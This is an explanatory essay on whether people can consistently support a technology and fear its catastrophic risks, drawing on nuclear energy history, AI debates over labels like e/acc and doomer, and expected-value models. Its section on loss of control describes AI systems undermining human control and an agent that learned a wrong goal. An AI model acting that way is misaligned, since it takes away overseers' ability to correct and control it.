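# Can the same people support a technology and fear its catastrophic risks?

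## The question and the distinctions it needs

Some of the people who build or promote a powerful technology also think it could kill a great many people. Some of the physicists who developed nuclear energy in the 1940s and afterwards held both views, as do some of the people now developing artificial intelligence (AI). Alvin Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of American reactor research, from 1955 to 1973. Roberto and Nestor (2014), in *Alvin M. Weinberg*, call him a "tireless promoter" of nuclear energy and quote his remark that "we nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in a conference speech that he was "a true technology optimist" and then that he was "deeply afraid" (*Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, 2025).

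Some people think it is sensible to support a technology and fear its catastrophic risks, just as a surgeon can recommend an operation and worry about the anaesthetic. Others consider the combination confused, or a rationalization by people whose careers depend on continuing the work. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from the words "support" and "fear", each of which covers several attitudes that a person can hold separately.

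### Support, concern and the size of the harm

Supporting a technology can mean expecting it to bring a net benefit, approving of its development, working on it, or wanting it sooner. An engineer who would like every country to ban a system may still work on it because she thinks that others will build it anyway and do it worse. A libertarian may approve of research that he expects to do little good. Someone who expects enormous benefits from a technology may still want it later, if a delay would make it safer without losing those benefits. Wanting the technology sooner is the hardest of these to reconcile with fear, at least if more time would reduce the danger.

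The word "optimist" adds a further trap. Clark uses it mainly for people who expect very capable AI to arrive, perhaps soon, and that is a forecast about power, which belongs to none of the four forms of support. A meteorologist who expects a hurricane is not in favour of hurricanes. (Clark does add that he is hopeful about getting the technology to work for people.)

Concern, the counterpart of support, means believing that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify acting differently. By this definition, an engineer who calmly puts the odds of disaster at one in a thousand and wants the plant moved away from the city is concerned, while a nervous airline passenger who knows that flying is safe is not. Acting differently could mean more testing, a slower schedule or an independent regulator rather than a halt. A critic who counts only resignation as a sign of concern is using a much stricter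 definition.

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most catastrophes are not existential. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classes a world war with conventional weapons as a horrible but endurable disaster, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

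Official definitions of these risks vary widely. The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022) title counts a risk as existential only if it could cause human extinction, and defines a "global catastrophic risk" as one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, sets a far lower threshold. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" covers AI-related incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, a toll an airliner crash can reach, or do more than a billion dollars of damage.

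Weinberg's 1979 essay *Nuclear Energy* cites an official estimate that the very worst reactor accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths and 45,000 additional cancers. A 1978 article in Physics Today puts the deaths from the two atomic bombs of 1945 at more than 200,000. Both are catastrophes by any definition, though far short of extinction. Someone who says that a technology "could be catastrophic" might mean harm on either of these scales or extinction, and supporting the technology anyway seems much odder as the harm they have in mind gets larger.

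Even the meaning of "existential catastrophe", the top of the scale, is not completely clear, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Suppose a plague leaves ten thousand survivors. We could call it an existential catastrophe only if their descendants never rebuild, or we could call it one immediately because they seem unlikely to rebuild. If we judge by the odds, we also have to choose between counting the loss of expected value and the loss of potential. The difference is small for most of the people whose views matter here, but it becomes important when someone fears a permanent bad outcome in which humans survive.

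### Three questions that sound like one

"Can support and concern coexist?" could be a question about whether the beliefs are consistent, whether people hold both at once, or whether someone who acts on the support can be sincere about the concern.

Whether two beliefs are consistent is a question for logic and for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. To answer it, one states both beliefs exactly and checks whether both could be true. "This will probably do more good than harm" and "there is a one-in-fifty chance that it kills millions" can both be true. Whether approving of the technology is then reasonable depends on the size of the benefits, on what would happen without it, and on how much worse extinction is than other disasters. Opinion polls have no bearing on these questions, because even if nine people in ten held both beliefs, all nine could be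 confused.

Polls can help show whether people support a technology and fear its risks at the same time, provided each respondent answers questions about both. If half of a sample thought AI wonderful and harmless and the other half thought it useless and deadly, the averages would suggest a public that sees large benefits and large dangers, even though no respondent saw both. A single scale from "against" to "in favour" has a similar problem, because someone torn between strong feelings and someone with no feelings at all may both choose the middle. Experiments can go further than surveys. A psychologist can tell people something new about a technology's benefits and see whether their estimates of its risks change too. Such work can show how people combine the two judgements, but not whether they should combine them that way.

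Sincerity has to be judged person by person, from what each wrote in private, told officials and gave up, and from whether they tried to change anything. Concern, as defined here, includes thinking that a danger should change what is done, so a concerned person with influence ought to have used some of it. But staying in the job is ambiguous evidence, because a hypocrite would stay and so would someone who honestly believes that a less careful rival would take over. Warnings are also hard to interpret, because saying that one's product might overpower humanity is also a claim that the product is very powerful. A warning is better evidence if it harms the speaker's own interests, though it still leaves room for self-deception, since someone can sincerely believe in the danger and still let their salary determine what they think should be done about it.

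People on both sides of the debate conflate these questions. "If they really believed it, they would stop" is a charge of insincerity, but it works only if concern and continued work cannot reasonably go together, which is the point in dispute. The usual reply, that seeing both benefits and risks is not contradictory, may be correct without answering the charge, because people often hold contradictory beliefs sincerely and also profess consistent ones they do not hold.

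### Fission, reactors and bombs

The nuclear energy discussed here comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and roughly two more neutrons. Those neutrons can split other nuclei, creating a chain reaction.

A power reactor keeps the chain reaction at a steady rate and uses the heat to generate electricity. Its fuel is mostly uranium-238, which does not sustain the reaction, so the reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb. The danger comes from the radioactive material that builds up inside, which Weinberg puts at 15 billion curies for a large power reactor. One curie is the radioactivity of a gram of radium. The reactor's radioactivity cannot be switched off, and a week after shutdown the material still gives off about 8,500 kilowatts of heat. If the cooling fails, the fuel melts, and this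 meltdown can release radioactivity into the surroundings.

Unlike a reactor, a fission bomb lets the chain reaction grow uncontrolled, in a compact mass of nearly pure material, within about a millionth of a second. That material may be highly enriched uranium, as at Hiroshima, or plutonium, as at Nagasaki. Plutonium links the two technologies, because uranium-238 turns into it by absorbing neutrons inside a reactor.

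A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb as its trigger. The first explosion compresses and heats forms of hydrogen until their nuclei join together, which is called fusion and releases still more energy. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb far more powerful than a bomb that uses fission alone, and the largest American test, in 1954, was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A physicist could therefore accept the fission bomb and be horrified by the hydrogen bomb without changing any principle.

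### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence means an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The term doesn't specify what the system would do with that ability. Clark quotes a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas analysis that describes two scenarios in which machines surpass human intelligence. In one, they learn to produce everything and scarcity disappears; in the other, they turn malevolent and humanity dies out.

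Researchers worry most about loss of control, which does not require malevolence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this can happen only if the systems are able to undermine human control, they tend to use that ability, and people deploy them where they have the access to do harm. The tendency could come from someone's instructions or from misalignment, meaning that a system has goals that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended.

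A small experiment in the report shows how misalignment can arise by accident. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, always with the coin in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and nothing in its training had revealed the difference.

People can also lose control without any resistance from AI systems, by handing over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. The report focuses on systems that actively undermine control, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts this passive handover as loss of control. Loss of control in this wider sense does not require superintelligence, and a superintelligent system that stayed under human control would not count as an example.

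Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures in computing, raised this worry decades ago. Experts still disagree widely about how likely it is. Some find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the plausibility of such scenarios as weak but held that the finding still justified continued monitoring. By the definition above, this is a mild form of concern, because it combines a low estimate of the risk with the view that the risk should affect what institutions do.

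### Same object, same time

Many cases that look like support combined with fear turn out to be something else, and two checks catch most of them.

The first is whether the support and the fear are directed at the same thing. A physicist who supports nuclear power stations and fears nuclear bombs has no conflict to explain, because they are different machines. In his 1979 essay, Weinberg defends nuclear power and calls the possible release of a reactor's radioactivity "the primary issue", so his support and his fear were both directed at reactors.

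People can disagree about how separate two objects are. Weinberg thought that power stations had little to do with the spread of nuclear weapons, since most of the world's bombs had come from reactors designed for that purpose. The Carter administration was less sure, and in 1977 it halted the commercial reprocessing of used reactor fuel, which separates out the plutonium, because it feared proliferation. Someone who agrees with Weinberg can support power stations and condemn the bomb without conflict, but someone who shares the administration's fear has to weigh one against the other.

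The line is even harder to draw in AI. A person can welcome software that reads X-rays and fear a superintelligence, because the two are different objects. But one general-purpose model can have both helpful and harmful uses. In a single bill, the State of California credited AI with potential advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting and warned of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Someone who fears misuse may hope to keep the model and block the harmful uses. That hope is weaker for loss of control, because the ability to plan and act without supervision is high on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s list of relevant capabilities and is also a major focus of AI developers.

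The second check is whether the person held both attitudes at the same time. A scientist who builds a weapon in one decade and denounces it in the next may have changed his mind, which wouldn't show that support and concern can coexist. Dated documents are better evidence here than memoirs, because anyone who has come to regret a technology has a reason to remember doubting it early. A translator's note in *社会制度と原子力(その 2)* (Weinberg, 1996), the Japanese version of a later essay, traces Weinberg's "Faustian bargain" passage to a 1971 lecture, when he still ran Oak Ridge and promoted reactors. The balance between his two attitudes did shift. He wrote in 1979 that he had been comfortable with the industry's record until that March, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and that the accident suggested the experts had underestimated the odds. In the same essay,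 he also argued that Three Mile Island could be the salvation of nuclear energy.

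## What the words optimist, pessimist and accelerationist claim

An AI researcher might think advanced AI has a 60% chance of turning out very well and a 10% chance of killing everyone, and want progress to slow down. She could fairly call herself an optimist, since she thinks a very good outcome is more likely than not. But a colleague who heard only the 10% estimate might well call her a doomer.

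Both labels leave out most of what she thinks. "Optimist", "pessimist" and "accelerationist" can each describe a person's view of the most likely outcome, the probability of the worst one, how soon the technology will arrive, whether people can steer it, how fast they should develop it, or what would count as a good future. Suppose she also expects AI to match people at most work within ten years, thinks laws and engineering can change the outcome, and wants humans to remain in charge.

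| Claim | Her view | Label it might earn her |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | Very good (60%) | Optimist |
| Probability of the worst outcome | Extinction (10%) | Pessimist or doomer |
| Arrival | Within ten years | Optimist about the technology's power |
| Steering | Possible, with effort | Optimist about people |
| Pace | Slower | "Decel", a hostile short form of decelerationist |
| Good future | Humans remain in charge | Humanist |

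None of these views contradicts another. Someone else could share both of her probabilities and want AI sooner, perhaps because he thinks a delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Her two numbers also leave 30% unaccounted for, which might mean modest benefits or a permanent dictatorship. (Whether she should support the work at those odds is a problem for decision theory, and no label will solve it.)

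"Pessimist" also has more than one meaning. The writer Jason Crawford, in *Why I'm a proud solutionist*, mentions the economic historian Robert Gordon, who calls himself "the prophet of pessimism" because he thinks the days of high American growth are over. Gordon is pessimistic about how much technology will do. Crawford also mentions critics who accuse optimists of ignoring the risk of catastrophes such as nuclear war, and people often call these critics pessimists too. The two kinds of pessimism conflict on AI, because someone who expects new technology to disappoint has less reason to fear that it will overpower us.

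### Danaher's analysis of techno-optimism

Philosophers have written more about pessimism than about optimism, and hardly anyone had tried to define techno-optimism carefully before John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism*. Danaher defines it as the stance that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. By "stance" he means a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person commits to over time.

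Optimism requires the good to outweigh the bad overall, so improvement alone isn't enough. Danaher imagines a miserable world where the only change is that everyone gets an extra ice cream each week. The change improves that world but doesn't justify optimism about it.

Techno-optimism can be strong, moderate or weak. In the strong form, the good is certain to outweigh the bad by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for this. In the moderate form, the good is more likely than not to outweigh the bad by a moderate margin, and technology plays an important part. In the weak form, the good may only narrowly outweigh the bad, and technology helps without being decisive. People can mix these forms. Our researcher is moderate about the probability that the good will outweigh the bad, and strong about how good the likely outcome would be.

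Her 10% doesn't affect her rating, because Danaher's scale measures how likely the good is to prevail and by how much, but not how bad things get if it doesn't. A second researcher who also said 60%, but expected only mild disappointment otherwise, would get the same rating. The weak form of optimism requires so little that someone who gives extinction a 95% chance could qualify. Danaher grants that we might question whether a bare possibility can sustain optimism, though he thinks it gives at least some reason for hope and action.

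Danaher's definition leaves room for people who like technology but fear one piece of it, because it concerns optimism about technology as a whole. He thinks it would be a stretch to call the nuclear bomb good on balance. He also separates optimism about the present from optimism about the future. Writers such as Steven Pinker, who argue that life has improved enormously over the past 250 years or so, often admit that the gains are fragile, and someone who thinks we have a lot to lose may worry more about losing it.

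Danaher says a defence of techno-optimism needs four premises: the relevant facts, the values by which to judge them, the judgement that the good prevails by those values, and the claim that technology is a large part of the reason. Critics have attacked all four. People disagree about values, and Danaher responds by showing gains on so many of them (lifespan, poverty, education) that the critic has few left to appeal to. Others say that we get used to every improvement and end up no happier, which may be true of happiness but hardly of lifespan. Environmental critics say that growth will run out of resources. Optimists reply with examples like the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011, and the critics answer that total resource use keeps rising. Danaher concedes that machines alone can't justify optimism, since people can use them for good or ill.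 A society also needs institutions that pick out the useful ideas.

The objection he takes most seriously is that nobody can know the future of technology well enough to be optimistic about it. He calls this "in a sense, unassailable", but points out that it counts equally against pessimism. He offers a modest version of optimism based on human agency. Technology could help the good prevail, and whether it does depends partly on what people do together. People are more likely to do the right things if they believe they can succeed, so he concludes that they should cultivate that belief and act on it.

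Danaher's evidence that such beliefs help comes from psychology. In studies of people with HIV or breast cancer, and of couples, those with positive beliefs about their own ability to make things go well tended to have better outcomes. It is hard to generalise from these studies to a civilisation. Confidence may reduce a patient's stress and help her look after herself, but it may just lead an industry to build faster. Danaher does guard against complacency, since his optimist has to act rather than assume that everything will be fine. David Karpf, in *On technological optimism and technological pragmatism*, doubts the psychology. He responds to the technology writer Stewart Brand, who argued in 1995 that people invest in the future when they think things are getting better and grab what they can when they think things are getting worse. Karpf thinks the reverse is just as plausible, with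 optimists grabbing everything without guilt and pessimists saving for hard times.

### Crawford's distinction, and solutionism

Crawford, a former software engineer, founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes technological progress. His *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism*, published by The Roots of Progress, separates expecting things to go well from deciding to work for a good outcome. He thinks the expectation should follow the facts, so it varies with the subject. At the time of writing, he was mildly optimistic about the fight against coronavirus and fairly pessimistic about American politics. But he thinks a person should decide to work for a good outcome however bleak the facts look, and he borrows a motto associated with the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci: "pessimism of the intellect, optimism of the will". This distinction lets people stay optimistic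 in the second sense without adjusting their forecasts to stay cheerful.

An engineer can believe that a technology may well end in disaster and still work to prevent that, because prescriptive optimism requires only the belief that effort can improve the outcome. It excludes only fatalists who do nothing, so we can infer very little from it about what she works on. People who campaign for an international ban on superintelligence and people who try to build it are both acting on that belief.

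Crawford later proposed dropping both words. In 2021 he wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that we should be "fundamentally neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists", a line he repeated on his blog, The Roots of Progress. He thought optimists can be too quick to dismiss problems and pessimists too reluctant to believe in solutions. A solutionist accepts that the problems are real and tries to solve them.

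That's hard to object to, so it may not settle much. A good test is *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a 2024 exchange between Clara Collier and Crawford, who both accept it in spirit. Collier, who edits *Asterisk* magazine, spoke for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Both of them love technology, think its risks are real and want people to work on reducing them. Both are also enthusiastic about killing airborne germs with far-ultraviolet light, Collier because it might stop an engineered pandemic and Crawford because it might also get rid of ordinary colds and flu.

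Calling both Crawford and Collier solutionists would hide their disagreements about policy and forecasting. Crawford wants developers to test AI models before release, monitor them afterwards and plan ahead for danger, but he opposes licences for chips or large training runs and any new agency with the power to approve systems. Collier is not committed for or against any of these measures, and she says aviation benefited from competent regulators. On forecasting, Crawford says that people in his movement tend to refuse to put a number on the risk of catastrophe when there are too many unknowns. Collier is also wary of such numbers, but she thinks it is far too strong to say that nothing can be known about where AI is going over the next few years or decades.

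Critics of Silicon Valley, especially Evgeny Morozov, had already used "solutionism" for the habit of treating every social problem as something an app can fix, and they still do. Pajot (2025), writing for the French think tank Ifri, describes techno-solutionism as the common foundation of most of the elites who run the big technology companies. So anyone who identifies as a solutionist in a different sense must immediately explain the difference.

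Other replacements have done no better. Karpf tried "worrier" and then "pragmatist", but admitted that Brand had already used the second in an "eco-pragmatist manifesto" in favour of nuclear power and geoengineering. Karpf uses *pragmatist* to mean someone who thinks nuclear power isn't practical any time soon. The essay *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* offers another name, which Crawford has also adopted. He spent 2025 publishing chapters of a *Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. Most of the new names for people aren't worth keeping, though the distinction between forecast and resolve is.

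### Is "technology" too broad to have an opinion about?

Techno-optimists and solutionists both take a view of technology in general. In July 2023 Holly Elmore, an advocate of pausing AI development, argued that this is a mistake because technology isn't one kind of thing. The category includes ploughs, butterfly hair clips, computer viruses and the glucose monitors that keep diabetics alive. Their shared features are too abstract for us to predict whether the next technology will help or hurt. She also accused technology's boosters of skewing the record, since they tend to leave out nuclear and chemical weapons, which governments restricted without any obvious loss to progress. AI is a technology, but Elmore thinks we could just as fairly call it a weapon or, eventually, an alien mind, and each category would lead us to a different forecast. She advises looking at how AI in particular might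 go wrong.

One commenter defended the general view that technology is usually good as a default that evidence about AI can override. Most of us believe that lying is wrong, and that rule is sensible even though some lies are justified, because it makes us ask for a good reason before we lie. The commenter thought the default about technology could work the same way and help correct for a common bias against anything new. The commenter had seen no good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe by default.

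A second defence was that nobody has a superintelligence to test, so we should use the largest available group of past cases, which is all technology. This defence is much weaker, because a large sample helps only if its members resemble the thing we want to predict, and a thousand years of successful ploughs is little evidence about an alien mind. Elmore also noticed that the sample is biased towards survival, since we wouldn't be here to count a technology that had wiped us out.

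Despite these objections, the default still holds in a limited form. It applies to the likely outcome, and our researcher's 60% is consistent with it. It is a much weaker guide to her 10%, because a long record of mostly good results can coexist with a small chance of a terrible one, particularly from something new. The commenter seems to have agreed. They thought AI would probably be good, possibly the best technology ever, but that its existential risk was far too high, and they supported safety research and careful regulation. Elmore and her critic disagreed about which general rule to start from, but both thought the danger should change what people do.

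### What accelerationists want to speed up

People who use the word "accelerationist" have wanted to speed up very different things, and some hoped the result would be collapse. The word therefore is less precise than it sounds, though its reference to speed makes it seem more specific than "optimist".

The critic Benjamin Noys gave the word "accelerationism" its modern theoretical sense around 2010, using it to criticize French theorists of the 1970s, including Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard. They had suggested that people might escape capitalism by pushing its own disruptive forces further. Noys thought this amounted to hoping that things would get worse so that they could get better. The British philosopher Nick Land had taken the idea much further in the 1990s. He treated capitalism and machine intelligence as a single runaway process and celebrated it for its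 own sake, without promising that people would benefit from it or even survive it.

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed a left-wing version of accelerationism in a 2013 manifesto. They thought capitalism was holding technology back, and they wanted to speed up automation and scientific progress so that people could work less and move beyond capitalism. They accused Nick Land of confusing speed with acceleration, because he wanted to go faster in the direction capitalism had set. They wanted society to choose the direction. Violent extremists on the far right also use the name, but they want to speed up social collapse.

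Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022 with a tweet from the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos, later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several people replied by asking what it was, and the political scientist Samo Burja said that "accelerationism" had become just a buzzword. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the basic ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

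Their argument starts from thermodynamics. They say that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up, and that this tendency successively produced life, intelligence and companies. On this view, capitalism is also a form of intelligence, because it directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow, an idea they credit Land with emphasising. They add the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more, and argue that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety. They conclude that markets should decide what to do with a new technology and that people should help the whole process along.

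Even if the physics is right about which futures are likely, we'd still need a reason to want them. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe prefers to recycle her nutrients. Effective accelerationists also have trouble explaining why anyone needs to push technology forward, since they claim, in a line Santiago Cortés quotes in *E/acc rising*, that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Crawford's progress movement has a simpler reason to want speed, because its members think progress is fragile and may already be slowing down.

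The founders of e/acc give no probability of human extinction in the *Notes*, where they write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They expect that consciousness will have to move into machines to reach the stars. They tell people alarmed about AI not to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones would outcompete them. That argument answers the fear of a universe with no conscious experience in it, but not the fear that people will die.

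They have also accepted risk in more general terms. In a 2023 conversation with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Beff argued for more variety in markets and AI models, saying "There's more potential for downside, sure, but there's also more potential for upside" (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, an unofficial and loosely worded transcript). He was talking about civilisation's ability to adapt, and it isn't clear that he meant the downside to include extinction. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that Beff does not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness in it would be worth less. This account is second-hand, and the argument as reported is strange, because an outcome can be bad and still happen. The commenter supplies the missing step with a belief that markets naturally keep AI in line, so the argument gives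 no reassurance to anyone who doesn't share that belief.

On this evidence it would be unfair to say that e/acc's founders want humanity to die. But they disagree with their opponents about the last row of the table as well as the second. If conscious machines replaced humans, most people would call it the worst catastrophe in history, while someone with no special attachment to biological life might call it a success.

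In that conversation, Andreessen asked whether his view counted as e/acc, and Beff told him he had "nailed it". Andreessen said most accelerationists want to break things, while he wanted more material progress, which he thought had stagnated since the 1970s. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argues that growth is the source of everything good and that technology is the only perpetual source of growth. He also argues that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls such deaths "a form of murder".

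Andreessen includes Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord in his list of "patron saints", but he writes that machines work for us and that people will always be the masters of technology. He borrows Land's account of what drives technology but puts humans in control. He says little about catastrophe. He puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he calls a six-decade campaign of demoralisation, alongside "sustainability" and "tech ethics". This may explain why he thinks people worry, but he neither estimates the danger nor argues that it is small. He does say that his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. His firm's investments in technology companies are also relevant, although plenty of people who reject his conclusions invest in such companies too.

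About six weeks after the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a reply called *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that delaying technology usually does great harm, but he thought AI was different from other inventions because a superintelligence could kill everyone. He proposed speeding up the technologies that help people defend themselves, an approach he called d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples include vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools that help the public check claims. He reasoned that where defence is easier than attack, people can stay safe without giving one government or company control over everyone else.

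Buterin returned to the subject in January 2025, in an essay that has "acc" in its title but also considers slowing AI down in an emergency. If defence wasn't enough, he suggested making AI's users, developers and suppliers legally liable for harm. If that looked too weak, he would consider a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, to gain time.

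By November 2025, the word "accelerationist" had lost most of its earlier meaning. Berkman Klein Center's *Jason Crawford* page, which advertised a debate at Harvard that month, described accelerationists as people who "see AI as a force for human progress". That description would include Buterin and quite possibly our researcher, who wants to slow down.

### Who is a doomer?

Before anyone applied "doomer" to AI, people used it for those who expected oil shortages or climate change to bring down civilisation. The word describes a forecast but also implies something about the forecaster's state of mind. In the 2023 conversation on diyhpl.us, Beff describes a "doomer rabbit hole" of nihilism that physics had pulled him out of, and says his friends were so depressed by what they read online that he wanted to spread positivity instead. He soon turns to "decels", who he says want to slow technology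 down because they want to control it. Neither his worry about people's mental health nor his accusation about their motives bears on whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

Many people whose views attract the label reject it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that the label made him angry. He said that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to treat much better within a few years, and that he understood very well the harm slower progress could do. Collier instead called many effective altruists "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists" who worry mostly about AI and gene synthesis. Crawford replied that they might be techno-optimists at heart and still end up as Luddites in practice if they weren't careful about politics.

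Karpf rejects the attitude as well as the name. He writes that "Doomerism isn't the answer", and by doomerism he means a reflexive pessimism that distracts people from practical questions such as how to regulate generative AI. But many of the people others call doomers are proposing regulations, which makes them pragmatists by his standard.

Even P(doom), the number that is supposed to identify a doomer, is unclear. It is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, but Collier has heard conversations in which one person meant human extinction and the other meant a future where AI keeps humans on Earth as if in a lush nature reserve.

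### The case for keeping the labels

Despite these faults, the words are useful because they are short, and people who want to know roughly where someone stands don't have time for six questions. People may also learn more from a label than its definition states, if the views it covers tend to go together.

There is some reason to think that a person's forecast, preferred pace and trust in regulators go together. Bayeslord said in 2023 that e/acc spread because many people already held its beliefs but had no name for them. Crawford thinks his movement and effective altruism differ partly in temperament, with his movement excited about what could go right and effective altruism worried about what could go wrong. If temperament shapes all three, then learning one helps us guess the others. For example, someone who puts "e/acc" next to their name online probably opposes licences for large AI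 models.

A label can itself cause agreement, though, because people who join a side may adopt its other opinions in order to belong. Effective accelerationists chose their name partly to tease effective altruists, and Santiago Cortés compares the turnover of such identities in the technology world to fast fashion. To find out whether a label predicts policy views, a researcher would have to ask people about each claim separately and then check whether knowing their label improved predictions based on those answers.

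What we learn from a label also depends on who chose it. If someone picked it for herself, we learn at least which group she wants to belong to, while "doomer" and "decel" often reveal more about the speaker. Labels are least useful for describing people who hold an unusual combination of views. People will expect our researcher to oppose a slowdown if they hear she is an optimist, and to think humanity probably won't survive if they hear she is a doomer.

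## When it is consistent to favour a technology that might kill everyone

Whether a 10% chance of extinction is too high depends on what people would gain by taking it and what else they could do. Decision theorists usually compare options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If the only options are to build a technology now or never build it, the comparison takes one line of algebra.

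Suppose the world has a value of 1 without the technology and 0 if everyone dies. Suppose also that the technology multiplies the world's value by 1 + g if it works, and kills everyone with probability p. The expected value of building it is (1 − p)(1 + g), which is more than 1 whenever p is below g/(1 + g). If success would make the world 25% better, g is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Someone who expects that benefit and puts the risk at 15% should prefer building the technology to never building it, even if the risk frightens her.

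The threshold rises with the benefit. It is about 1% for a technology that would make the world 1% better, and 50% for one that would make it twice as good. The threshold falls if the worst outcome is worse than extinction. For example, if failure meant a permanent tyranny with a value of −1, the 20% threshold would drop to 11%.

### Four options and one set of beliefs

Real choices usually include more options than building now and never building. Suppose the same person thinks that waiting would let safety researchers cut the risk from 15% to 5%, but that postponing the benefits would lose 2% of the world's value. She also knows of a careless rival whose version would carry a 30% risk.

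| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Build later, at 5% risk | 0.95 × 1.25 × 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Build now, at 15% risk | 0.85 × 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Never build | 1 | 1.00 |
| Leave it to the rival, at 30% risk | 0.70 × 1.25 | 0.88 |

Someone who expects a technology to bring a net benefit can support it and still want to delay it. If a delay is impossible because a rival will go ahead anyway, she would rather build it now herself. She might therefore campaign for a pause one year and join a laboratory the next because her options have changed, not her views, though an observer might call her a hypocrite.

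She could also hold her position with somewhat different numbers. If success would make the world only 10% better, building now would be worth 0.94, which is worse than never building, while building later would still be worth 1.02. She would then oppose the current project but support a slower one. This shows that someone can consistently support a technology and fear its catastrophic risks, but not that anyone's actual estimates justify doing both.

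### How much is more consumption worth?

The formula does not specify how large g could be. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) tried to estimate it from the value that people put on their own lives. According to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from his research institute, SIEPR, Jones had been watching AI developers and investors praise the technology and warn about it at the same time, and his first rough calculations surprised him.

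In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. (He says the risk figures are "completely made up".) People can stop whenever they like and keep the standard of living they have reached. Another year of AI is therefore worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts the current American ratio at about six, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year. As they get richer, another dollar matters less to them and another year of life matters more, so the ratio eventually reaches ten and they should stop.

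How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. When γ is 2, each doubling does half as much good as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

| γ | Years of AI growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
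| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

So two people who agree about the technology could accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or refuse anything above 2%, because they disagree about how much money improves people's lives. The result is just as sensitive to the risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is five, which is below six, so people should never start, whichever of the three values of γ they hold.

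In Jones's richer model, everyone faces a single risk, at the moment AI is adopted. He compares total welfare with and without AI and finds the risk at which they are equal. This is the g/(1 + g) rule, except that he calculates the benefit instead of assuming it. He also considers a "singularity" that makes everyone infinitely rich at once. When γ is 2, on a scale where death is 0, a year of American life today is worth 6 and a year of infinitely rich life is worth 7. Infinite wealth would improve life by only a sixth, which gives a threshold of one in seven, or about 14%. But at the rate Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring people half of that benefit anyway, so the threshold falls to about 7%. When γ is 1, the value of a year of life has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain death is worth taking. Jones finds this unappealing, and so do many economists,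 who tend to assume that γ is above 1.

### Why longer lives change the answer

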